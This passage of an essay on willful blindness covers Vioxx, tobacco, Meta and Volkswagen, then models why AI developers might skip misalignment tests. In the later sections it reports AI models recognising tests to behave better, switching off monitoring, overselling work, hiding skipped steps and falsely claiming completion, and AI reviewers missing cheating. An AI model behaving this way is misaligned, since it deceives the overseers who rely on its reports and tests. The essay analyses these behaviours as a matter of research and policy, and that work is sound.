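Merck's scientists had reason to suspect that Vioxx could harm the heart. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Vioxx spares the stomach lining by blocking only COX-2. But the body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, while thromboxane, which promotes them, depends mainly on COX-1. A drug that reduces prostacyclin and leaves thromboxane alone might therefore cause clots. Psaty (2004) told a Senate committee that Merck scientists had predicted in November 1996 that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease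 than patients on an aspirin-like drug. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that Merck sponsored in 1996–97, in which the drug roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine. Merck officials then asked the academics who had run the study to soften their interpretation, and they did.

Merck nonetheless ran no early trial designed to count heart attacks. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* points out that Merck had good reason to concentrate on stomach damage, since drugs can have any number of side effects and that was the known drawback of this kind of painkiller. In a letter published with *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer wrote that before approval the company had tested Vioxx in about 60 randomized trials with about 10,000 patients and found no statistically significant excess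 of clots. It had also set up a panel of independent experts to review every suspected heart problem in its later trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

The critics answered that those trials could hardly have found anything. They were short, excluded patients at high risk and lacked the tests that detect heart damage, such as an electrocardiogram at the end. Above all, they were small, so each could expect to see few heart attacks. Ten thousand patients in 60 trials is about 170 per trial, of whom perhaps 100 took Vioxx. If the drug gave 0.5% of its users a heart attack during a trial, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 100 people (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The same calculation shows why Apollo's 100 runs were too few to test Astra. Merck could have learned more by pooling its trials. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Krumholz and his colleagues later did so, and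 he concluded that the pooled data would have revealed the danger in 2001.

Merck got a clearer warning in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial was meant to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than the older painkiller naproxen, and it did. But according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients, or roughly 20 people against 4. Merck said that naproxen must protect the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR could not show whether this was the reason, because it had no placebo group. A trial comparing heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx and patients taking a placebo would have shown whether Vioxx itself raised the risk.

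The New York Times reported in November 2004 that Merck's research and marketing executives had met in May 2000 to consider a study of Vioxx's heart risks and had decided against it. According to a slide prepared for the meeting, there was no compelling marketing need for the study, and commissioning it would send an unfavorable message. The concern about the message was reasonable, since the study would have suggested to doctors that Vioxx might cause heart attacks. A bad result would have required at least a stronger warning, and perhaps the withdrawal of a drug that had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003.

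In Merck's favor, it agreed in 2002 to a label that mentioned the cardiovascular findings, and it ran large trials after launch. One of these, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and it included a placebo group. When its safety data showed more heart attacks and strokes among the Vioxx patients after 18 months, Merck took the drug off the market the same month. A company determined not to find out would not have run a three-year trial with a placebo group and an expert panel on heart events. But Merck waited for a trial it wanted for another reason to settle the safety question, and patients kept taking the drug in the meantime.

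Some of Merck's conduct was concealment. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an internal analysis from April 2001 that pooled two trials of Vioxx in people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. It found a significant increase in deaths, and Merck did not tell the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or publish the analysis in good time. A reply to Mayer also accused Merck of striking 21 heart-related diagnoses from the list that its expert panel reviewed. According to the reply, Merck did this in December 1999, a week after VIGOR's safety board had asked for an analysis of heart problems, and backdated the change. Berman (2021) argues from internal emails that Merck knew of the increased risk while it promoted the drug.

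Merck has always denied this. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote for the company that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false". Mayer pointed out that all four people who wrote the critical article had been consultants for people suing Merck, and that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the jury trials by then. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims without admitting fault. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid $950 million in all. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts the possible harm at 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the excess rate in APPROVe to all 80 million users,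 many of whom took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients.

### The tobacco companies' agreement

By the end of 1953, scientists had published several studies linking smoking to lung cancer and had produced tumors in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. On January 4, 1954, the main American cigarette manufacturers ran a nationwide newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they promised to support disinterested research and publish the results. The body they created to fund this research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

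The companies were much less eager to do biological research themselves, by which they meant exposing animals or living cells to smoke. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* quotes William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, who said in a 2002 deposition that colleagues and superiors had told him of an agreement among the manufacturers not to do in-house biological research on the cigarettes they sold. Without tests on its own cigarettes, a company could read in a journal that tobacco tar caused tumors in mice and still truthfully say that it had no such result for its own brand.

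In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the government's racketeering case against the industry, Judge Kessler (2006) accepted that the manufacturers had an understanding of this kind, but the evidence also shows that they cheated. In a November 1968 paper on its need for biological research, discussed in a U.S. Department of Justice filing in the case, Philip Morris suspected rivals of already doing such work. In 1981 Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds reported that Philip Morris had kept laboratory animals on its American premises for at least three or four years. Philip Morris had also bought a laboratory in Cologne after its research chief, Helmut Wakeham, recommended it as a place to do things that the company was reluctant to do in the United States. He evidently thought the company needed the knowledge but preferred to keep it in Germany.

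Farone's testimony was secondhand. California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case* reports that at the trial he described the gentleman's agreement differently, as one not to compete over who sold the least hazardous cigarette. Philip Morris's lawyer also tried to get him to admit bias against the company, which had fired him. But the two versions of the agreement are consistent, because a manufacturer that advertised a safer cigarette would first have to test how dangerous its cigarettes were. Colby's complaint makes sense only if people at R.J. Reynolds thought there was an agreement to break.

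A damaging finding about their own brands would have undercut the manufacturers' public position that the link between smoking and disease was an "open question", and smokers' lawyers would have asked for it in court. *Borel* held manufacturers to the published science, but a jury could still find the cause of a smoker's cancer uncertain, and manufacturers could argue this much more easily without a company memo about tumors. For about forty years after the Frank Statement, no smoker who sued collected any damages.

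Unlike GM's engineers, the cigarette makers already knew the essential fact. Kessler found that they had known for decades that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, and had denied both in public. Managers also stopped some of their scientists' useful work. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele of Philip Morris showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed their laboratory in 1984, and its lawyers later sent both men letters accusing them of violating their confidentiality agreements. The companies' conduct resembles the pretended ignorance that Lord Sumner described in *The Zamora*.

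In 1998 the leading tobacco companies agreed to a settlement with more than 40 states, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) puts at $206 billion. Judge Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She ordered them to publish corrective statements and stop using descriptions like "light", but she could not make them give up past profits because an appeals court had ruled that out.

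### Meta and research on its own users

Meta spent years doing the kind of research that the cigarette makers had agreed not to do. Its social scientists studied how its products affected users, many of them teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and Congress a large collection of internal documents that included some of this research.

In 2020, Meta researchers working with the survey firm Nielsen asked some users to leave Facebook for a week. According to a brief made public in November 2025, which American school districts filed in their lawsuit against Meta, these users reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work, saying internally that hostile press coverage had tainted the result. The brief quotes an employee who worried that keeping quiet would be like what the tobacco companies did.

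Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped because the study's method was flawed. His objection is reasonable, because participants knew that they had stopped using Facebook, and people who believe it is bad for them may feel better because they expect to. In a published experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections and found only a small improvement in well-being. But this kind of flaw is a reason to design a better study, which Meta's researchers could have done. Whether the company avoided finding out therefore depends on why it did not fund one, which the two sides dispute.

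In September 2025 current and former employees made a broader accusation to Congress, that after Haugen's disclosures Meta's lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality, partly so that the company could later deny knowledge. Researchers said that lawyers had advised them to conduct sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, which would keep it out of court. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. They said that a German teenager had told researchers that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his little brother, and that a manager ordered the recording deleted. Meta called the accusations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. Meta could have approved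 that many studies even if lawyers had removed the most worrying questions from them. No court has ruled on the accusations.

Juries did reach verdicts on other claims in March 2026. On March 24, jurors in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, K.G.M., who said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and left her anxious and depressed. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) gives Meta's share as $4.2 million and that of Google, which owns YouTube, as $1.8 million. Half of the $6 million was punitive damages. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that the jurors found, by a vote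 of 10 to 2, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

The company denied the allegations, said that teenagers' mental health cannot be tied to a single app, and promised to appeal both verdicts. Google also said it would appeal, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform and that the jury had misunderstood it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Inquirer that the appeals had some strong grounds and that judges might reduce the verdicts or throw them out.

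### Do the verdicts punish companies for doing research?

Some of the evidence against Meta came from its own researchers. According to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), Meta relied on an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the courts let the cases go ahead because they concerned the design of the platforms. The plaintiffs could then demand internal documents in discovery, which the article describes as "where the cases were won." The New Mexico jurors saw employees' warnings that managers had disregarded.

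On March 29, 2026, CNBC concluded from this, in an article quoted by Currier (2026), that in-house research could become a liability for technology companies, which had once used it to show that they took the risks of their products seriously. Meta had started restricting its research teams after Haugen's disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic had hired many researchers to study how AI affects users, and would have to decide whether to keep paying for this work or suppress it. Tech Defused reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said Meta's researchers no longer seemed to have the freedom they once had.

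Critics of Meta blame its managers for what they did with the findings. The privacy group EPIC argues that the companies knew their designs harmed users and deployed them anyway to increase use. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm* cites internal data that came out in American lawsuits. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on an optional reminder to take a break. In 2023 it found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months, and that 22% of these recommendations led to a follow request. The institute found a consistent gap between such data and what Meta and TikTok had told European regulators.

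On this view, Meta could have escaped the worst of the verdicts by changing the feature or being candid about it. The New Mexico case supports that, since the state's complaint was largely that Meta had made reassuring public statements that its own staff had reason to doubt. Avoiding internal research would not have helped Meta much, because state investigators went undercover on the platforms and outside researchers testified. *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, 2026) describes the part one of those researchers, Damon McCoy, played in the trial. New Mexico's courts also treat a false statement as knowing if reasonable diligence would have shown the company that it was false. A company that had never studied children's safety would have had trouble explaining why it told parents that its platforms were safe.

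CNBC's worry is better supported in Los Angeles. Punitive damages there depend on whether the company knew of the danger, and internal studies are the most direct proof that it did. Jurors may also find them more persuasive than an expert's opinion about what a careful company would have found. The $375 million equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and the $6 million award is far smaller. But a company's lawyers have thousands of similar cases to consider, and a single damaging study can be used as evidence in every one of them.

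Both arguments can be right, because they are about different companies. Research protects a company whose managers will act on bad results, because the company can show a jury what it found and what it changed. If managers expect to ignore bad results, each study mainly creates evidence against them. Such a company's lawyers have a reason to discourage research, and the verdicts strengthened it. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports that some people have called for independent review of products' effects. With independent review, the people who will be held responsible for the results would at least no longer decide whether to investigate.

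### Volkswagen, which knew

Volkswagen knew its diesel cars broke the law and hid it. When its engineers could not get a diesel engine to meet American limits on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost, they wrote software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The car ran its emissions controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. AI testers fear that a language model may learn, without anyone intending it, to recognize tests and behave better during them.

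In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements of emissions from Volkswagen cars that did not match the official results. The company told regulators for more than a year that technical faults explained the difference, and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It confessed in September 2015, when the regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its new models. Employees had destroyed documents, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It spent many billions more buying back cars and compensating owners.

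Only Volkswagen's top executives might have been willfully blind. The company at first blamed a small group of engineers, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denied knowing about the software before September 2015. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, alleging that he had known earlier. Even if he was telling the truth, he would still have had to explain why he did not ask how his company had solved a problem that its competitors found so difficult.

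### Which cases fit

The five cases come out differently under the two-part test in *Global-Tech*.

| Case | Warning | Inquiry avoided | What knowing would have triggered | Outcome | Willful blindness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2002–14 | Stalls from the start of production; airbag failures from 2007 | Taking apart and comparing switches; searching its own crash data | Notice to the regulator within five working days, then a recall | $35 million penalty; $900 million forfeiture; about $595 million to victims | Partly, then concealment from 2012 |
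| Merck, 1996–2004 | Its scientists' own prediction; heart attacks in VIGOR | A placebo trial designed to count heart attacks | A stronger warning or withdrawal; lawsuits | Withdrawal; $4.85 billion settlement; guilty plea on marketing | Probably, as to the missing trial; some concealment |
| Tobacco, from 1954 | Published studies of smokers and mice | In-house biological tests of the brands on sale | Loss of the "open question" defense; proof for smokers who sued | $206 billion settlement; fraud ruling in 2006 | Yes, as to their own brands; concealment of the general danger |
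| Meta, from 2020 | Users felt better after a week without Facebook; staff warnings | A better study of quitting; allegedly, research on children in virtual reality | Warnings, changes to the design, punitive damages | $375 million and $4.2 million verdicts, which Meta said it would appeal | Partly; more fully if the whistleblowers are right |
| Volkswagen, to 2015 | Its engineers wrote the software | None | Loss of approval to sell the cars | Guilty plea; $4.3 billion in penalties | No, concealment |

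The cigarette makers' agreement comes closest to meeting the legal test. They had little doubt about what animal tests of their own brands would find, and they agreed not to run them. Merck took a similarly definite step if the account of the May 2000 meeting is right. But a jury would have had to decide whether its executives really believed that naproxen explained the heart attacks. Some of them may have, because the explanation was plausible in 2000, though it became less so with each new study.

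GM does not meet the test for willful blindness for most of the period, because the engineers who misclassified the stalls did not suspect that the airbags would fail. GM's habits about word choice and note-taking kept suspicion from spreading, so few people ever suspected enough to meet the test. Combining what its employees knew, as the court did in *Bank of New England*, would not show a decision to avoid finding out.

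These cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders learned about each of them from written records or from deaths and illnesses that others could count. A company that suspected a danger early, kept its suspicion out of every email and sold a product whose harm was hard to trace would not be on the list.

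## When not testing pays

Merck and the cigarette makers had commercial reasons not to run certain tests. A short calculation, using invented figures in millions of dollars, shows how strong such reasons can be.

### A developer's calculation

Suppose a developer about to release a model thinks there is a 10% chance that it is seriously misaligned. A misaligned model would do 5,000 of harm after release, and the developer would pay a share *s* of that in damages and fines. The share can be far below 100%, because many victims never trace their loss to the model and a company cannot pay more than it owns. The developer can run a test that costs 5 and catches serious misalignment 80% of the time. If the test finds something, the developer delays the release to fix the problem, and the delay costs 200.

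If the developer skips the test, it releases the model and can expect to pay 10% of 5,000*s*, or 500*s*. If it tests, it pays 5 for the test. The test has an 8% chance (10% × 80%) of finding misalignment, which adds 16 on average for the delay, and a 2% chance of missing it, which adds 100*s* on average. The expected cost of testing is therefore 21 + 100*s*, which is less than 500*s* only if *s* is above 21/400, or 5.25%.

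When all of the harm is counted, whoever bears it, releasing the model untested costs 500 on average and testing it first costs 121, so society would clearly be better off with the test. But a developer that expects to pay for 5% of the harm expects total costs of 25 if it doesn't test and 26 if it does, so it skips the test, which saves it 1 and costs everyone else 380.

The threshold has two parts. Write *c* for the cost of the test, *D* for the cost of the delay, *H* for the harm, *p* for the chance that the model is misaligned and *d* for the chance that the test catches it. The developer tests if

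*s* > *D*/*H* + *c*/(*p* × *d* × *H*).

Here *D*/*H* is 4%, and the part that depends on the price of the test is only 1.25%, so most of the developer's reluctance comes from what it would have to do if the test found misalignment. Greater suspicion of misalignment would make little difference, because *p* affects only the 1.25%. Even a developer that was 90% sure its model was misaligned would skip the test if it expected to pay for 4% of the harm.

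The calculation assumes that the developer knows these probabilities and cares only about its average cost. It also assumes that the delay fully fixes the problem, that the developer's share of the harm is the same whether or not it tested, and that the test never raises a false alarm. The last assumption favors testing. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, the developer would sometimes delay for nothing, and the threshold would rise to 7.5%. Testing would still be better for society, at a cost of 130 with the test and 500 without it.

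### Changing one thing at a time

| Change to the example | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Developer tests if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500*s* | 21 + 100*s* | 5.25% |
| The test is free | 500*s* | 16 + 100*s* | 4% |
| The test wrongly flags 5% of sound models | 500*s* | 30 + 100*s* | 7.5% |
| The developer must publish any finding, which costs it another 300 | 500*s* | 45 + 100*s* | 11.25% |
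| The fix makes the product worth 150 more | 500*s* | 9 + 100*s* | 2.25% |
| The law punishes knowing release more heavily | 500*s* | 21 + 100*s* | 5.25% |
| The law also fines a developer 100 if a model it never tested turns out to be misaligned | 500*s* + 10 | 21 + 100*s* | 2.75% |

Forced publication does the most damage. It raises the cost of a finding to the developer from 200 to 500, because customers leave or regulators take an interest. A developer that pays for 8% of the harm would have tested if it could keep the result private, but under the new rule it does not. The public still learns nothing from this developer, and more misaligned models reach the market. The example omits some benefits of publication, such as alerting other developers to look for the same behavior, but those benefits go to other people and don't give this developer a reason to test.

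A developer has more reason to test when fixing the problem would also improve the product. For example, customers would value a model that no longer invents earnings figures, and that gain can help offset the delay. This may be part of the difference between GM and Merck. GM could fit a stronger ignition switch, but Merck could not fix the Vioxx molecule, so a bad result could only reduce the drug's sales.

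Heavier punishment for knowingly releasing a misaligned model doesn't change the threshold. A developer that has found the problem would lose 200 by delaying or pay 5,000*s* after release, so it delays if *s* is above 4%. Every developer that tests in this example is above 5.25%, so it would delay anyway and the punishment never applies to it. The punishment might stop developers below 4% from releasing after a finding, but they don't test, so they never have one.

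The punishment can still help where a developer tests for another reason, perhaps because a large customer insists. With a share of 2%, such a developer would find the misalignment, expect to pay 100 in damages, and release the model rather than lose 200 by delaying. A penalty of more than 100 for knowing release would make it delay. That penalty also makes testing less attractive, so the customer has to press harder for it.

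In the last row of the table, the penalty also applies to developers that never looked for misalignment. A fine of 100 for harmful untested releases nearly halves the threshold, and a fine of 210 would remove it. A rule based on constructive knowledge would cover this developer, but the doctrine of willful blindness would not, because the developer puts the chance of misalignment at only 10%.

Besides deciding whether to test, a developer decides how thoroughly to search. In the model of dangerous-capability tests in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), the chance of failing to notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold is e^(−*R*), where *R* adds up the sensitivity of the tests from that threshold to the system's true level of danger. Doubling the sensitivity of every test reduces the chance of a miss to its square.

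Suppose the same is true of alignment tests, and that sensitivity rises in proportion to spending. Then a developer that spent 10 instead of 5 would miss 4% of misaligned models instead of 20%. With the other figures unchanged, the best amount for society would be about 16, which would catch more than 99% of misaligned models. A developer that pays for 6% of the harm would do best by spending about 3.6, which would catch 69%, and it could still truthfully announce that it tests every model for misalignment.

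### Do disclosure rules discourage testing?

Customers in this example don't mind buying an untested model, but real customers may distrust a developer that publishes nothing. In 1981, Sanford Grossman considered a market in which every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it. Buyers expect a silent seller's product to be of average quality among the silent sellers, so the best of them gains by disclosing. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and eventually buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

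This argument assumes that sellers already know their quality. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) asked whether sellers would choose to find out. They found, paradoxically in their view, that sellers will test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary but may not when it is mandatory. The reasoning is easiest to see when the test is free. If sellers may keep quiet, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so a seller gains nothing by not testing. If the law makes sellers reveal whatever they know, buyers can believe that a silent seller is ignorant, and they treat its product as average. A law against hiding bad results can therefore make it easier for a seller to avoid finding any.

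Testing an AI model well is costly, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing a developer has done. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market with both features. Each firm knows its product's expected risk and can pay to learn the actual risk, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Buyers bear the harm, and they cannot distinguish a firm that never investigated from one that investigated and kept quiet.

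Suppose half of all products are harmless and half are dangerous. A firm earns 25 if buyers know that its product is harmless, 9 if they know that it is dangerous, and 16 if they know only the average. If firms must disclose their test results, a firm that tests has an equal chance of earning 25 or 9, an average of 17. A firm that doesn't test earns 16, so the test is worth 1. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it from a firm that never tested. If it still earns 16 by staying silent, a firm that tests earns 20.5 on average, and the test is worth 4.5.

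Buyers may become suspicious of silent firms, which then earn only 13. This makes testing even more valuable, because buyers also suspect firms that have not tested. A firm that tests now earns 19 on average, compared with 13 for one that does not. If the test costs 3, firms will run it when disclosure is voluntary and skip it when disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. In their model, testing is still worth something under mandatory disclosure, so the mandate reduces testing but does not end it.

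More testing isn't always better. According to Harvard Law School's summary of this research, an owner who is allowed to keep bad news to himself will spend too much on investigating his property before he sells, for example by hiring a surveyor, because he can use good news to raise the price and ignore the rest. For this reason, Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they find. He thought that buyers, who may know something about a property that its owner does not, sometimes need the freedom to keep silent, because otherwise they would not investigate.

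The two findings are compatible. A firm with many customers cannot charge each one the full amount the product is worth to them, so customers get part of the benefit of better information. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth twice as much to society as to the firm. The profits in the example fit such a line, so the test is worth 1 to the firm and 2 to society. If the test costs 3, it is a waste, but voluntary disclosure encourages firms to run it. Mandatory disclosure discourages firms from running the test even if it costs 1.5, when it would be worth running for society.

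Either rule can therefore be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Shavell had assumed that buyer and seller start out knowing equally little. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, by Oren Bar-Gill and Ariel Porat, when the owner already knows more than the buyer, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. Developers nearly always know more about their models than their customers do. And if the harm from misalignment is even roughly as large as in the developer's calculation, where a test costing 5 is worth 379 to society, too much testing is not the main worry.

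The legal rule on compensation matters as much as the rule on disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to worry about the risk, because they know they will be compensated, and the disclosure rule makes no difference. The result is similar in the developer's calculation when *s* is 100%. Not testing costs the developer 500 and testing costs it 121, or 145 if it must publish, so it tests under either disclosure rule.

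Polinsky and Shavell find that the original problem returns if a firm pays only when it has been negligent, because every firm then takes just enough care in making the product to avoid paying. But the result might differ if a court asked whether the firm had tested enough, as the court did in *Borel*.

These economic models also assume that the harm falls on people who buy the product. A misaligned model can harm strangers, as GPT-6 Astra would have done if the outside targets in UK AISI's exercise had been real. Customers have less reason to pay extra to protect other people, so their suspicion of a developer that stays silent about testing puts less pressure on it to test.

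Other information helps customers use a product safely. Polinsky and Shavell mention a drug that is safer when patients take it with meals, and a car that skids in snow unless its owner drives slowly. Similarly, a customer who learns that a model sometimes switches off monitoring programs can run those programs where the model cannot reach them. This knowledge makes the model more valuable to the customer, which gives the developer a reason to look for such behavior and publish what it finds. But Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to keep hiding information that is sufficiently bad.

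A disclosure law also works only if someone can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes do this by compelling testimony under oath. They also assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm never tested, so an honest untested firm can't prove that it isn't hiding results. But a subpoena will reveal little if a firm had only a vague suspicion, didn't investigate it, and wrote nothing down.

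Raising the penalties for hiding a result may not help much either. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller who must pay damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value discloses it less often as the damages grow or as buyers become more likely to catch the seller. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing.

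Governments could instead order firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose everything, because disclosure rules would no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to specify the right tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. Every new model might by now recognize an alignment test that a regulator specified in 2024.

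If developers choose their own tests, they may choose undemanding ones. *Test Design* concerns sellers who decide what information to produce about their products, such as a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal hoping to tell employers about an encouraging reply. It concludes that simple pass/fail certificates will probably dominate such a market, and that a planner could raise the standard for a pass to get better information while spending less on testing. A developer that reports only whether its model passed has a similar reason to set a low standard.

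### People who would rather not know

So far I have treated the company as one person, but a particular person approves or cancels each test, and that person's costs differ from the company's. Suppose a manager bears 1% of whatever the company pays out, because she owns some of its shares, and another 9% of the cost of any delay, because she would lose her bonus. A test then costs her 1.65 on average and saves her 4*s*. She will run it only if the company's share of the harm is above about 41%, whereas the threshold for the company is 5.25%.

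Money may not be her only reason. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people avoid knowing how their choices affect others even when finding out is free. In their game, a decider chose between option A, which paid the decider $6, and option B, which paid $5. The choice also determined the payment to a stranger who had no say. In the open version, everyone knew that the stranger received $1 under A and $5 under B, and 74% of deciders gave up a dollar and chose B.

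In the hidden version, a coin toss had settled whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was best for both people. The decider could click a button to find out for free before choosing, but about 44% did not. In the games where the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of deciders chose B. Evidently, many people who would have been generous if they had known the stranger's payments were willing to take the extra dollar when they could avoid finding out. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, whether to others or to themselves.

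Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original experiment, replaced the computer with paper folders because some deciders may have stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort of clicking. A decider had to open either a folder marked as revealing the stranger's payments or one marked as not revealing them, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they could not tell who had chosen what.

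In the open version, 78% of deciders chose the generous option. In the hidden version, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. Only 22% of the deciders whose game had conflicting interests were generous, and all the ignorant deciders in that game took the $6. The experiment had just 54 students, half of them strangers who made no decisions, so these percentages rest on very few people. The researchers asked the strangers why they thought some deciders preferred not to look, and one answered that it was better to "remain in denial about the repercussions."

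Later work gives the finding much more support. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. People who could avoid it behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often than people who received it automatically. The results fit the idea that people look for an excuse that lets them think well of themselves.

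The rate varies widely, though. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 published studies of the same game, in which between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. More people look when looking is cheaper or when being fair costs them less, and fewer look under time pressure. Some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money. But studies of Norwegian participants, of donations, and of situations that depend on trust found no effect, and Grossman and Hua cannot fully explain why. Some of the ignorance, they note, is just inattention or muddled reasoning, which in a company would be negligence at most.

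The 40% figure does not estimate how many managers would cancel an alignment evaluation. The players who made the decisions were mostly students or paid online volunteers, and they gained a dollar at a stranger's expense. No one could sue them, and nobody's job was to click the button. An AI developer employs people whose job is to look for misalignment, and many of them chose that work because they want to find it. They will also have to answer to colleagues, and possibly a court, if they are wrong.

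The games do show that people sometimes avoid free information that would oblige them to act, even when they face no lawsuit. This is consistent with the developer's calculation, in which making the test free barely changes the decision. The calculation may also understate the problem, because a manager who expects no legal trouble may still prefer not to learn that she ought to delay the launch.

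Grossman and Hua also report that other people's reactions don't always correct this. In one experiment, observers still blamed an ignorant decision-maker less than an informed one. If directors and customers judge managers the same way, they will blame a manager who never learned about a problem less than one who learned of it and released the model after careful thought, even if the careful manager took a smaller risk.

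Defaults made a large difference in some of the experiments. In one study, people most often stayed ignorant when they had to ask for the information, less often when they had to choose whether to receive it, and least often when they received it unless they refused. A developer could copy the last arrangement by scheduling its larger tests automatically and sending the results to whoever signs off on the release. Anyone who wanted not to know would then have to cancel a test, which is the kind of deliberate act that *Global-Tech* requires for willful blindness.

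## Does the same incentive apply to AI developers?

The argument that AI developers have the same reason not to look rests on four premises: misalignment can go unnoticed in a model unless somebody searches hard for it, finding it is costly to the developer, the developer controls how hard it looks, and much of the harm from missing it falls on other people or comes later. The argument needs all four. The fourth matters, for example, because in the earlier calculation a developer that paid for the whole harm chose to test.

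### Can misalignment stay unseen?

Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra showed that a short test can easily miss rare misbehavior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* instead draws on evidence from ordinary use, mainly one researcher's work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they had not. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

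The researcher also had separate copies of the model review the work. They did reasonably well on simple cases, but they were much more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told to look for it and what form it might take. Even with those instructions, some missed it because they believed a misleading write-up. Runs that cheated could achieve less than honest ones and still look better to a reviewer. Developers use AI judges to grade many of their alignment tests, so the same weakness could hide misbehavior from developers.

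A reader of Anthropic's system cards would have expected both models to be very well aligned. Redwood's researcher offers several explanations for the gap. The researcher used the models in unusual ways, and Anthropic had probably relied too much on its own metrics and its staff's experience. Commercial incentives to understate problems, or other biases, might explain the rest. Only the commercial explanation resembles willful blindness, and the only argument for it is that the other explanations don't seem to account for everything.

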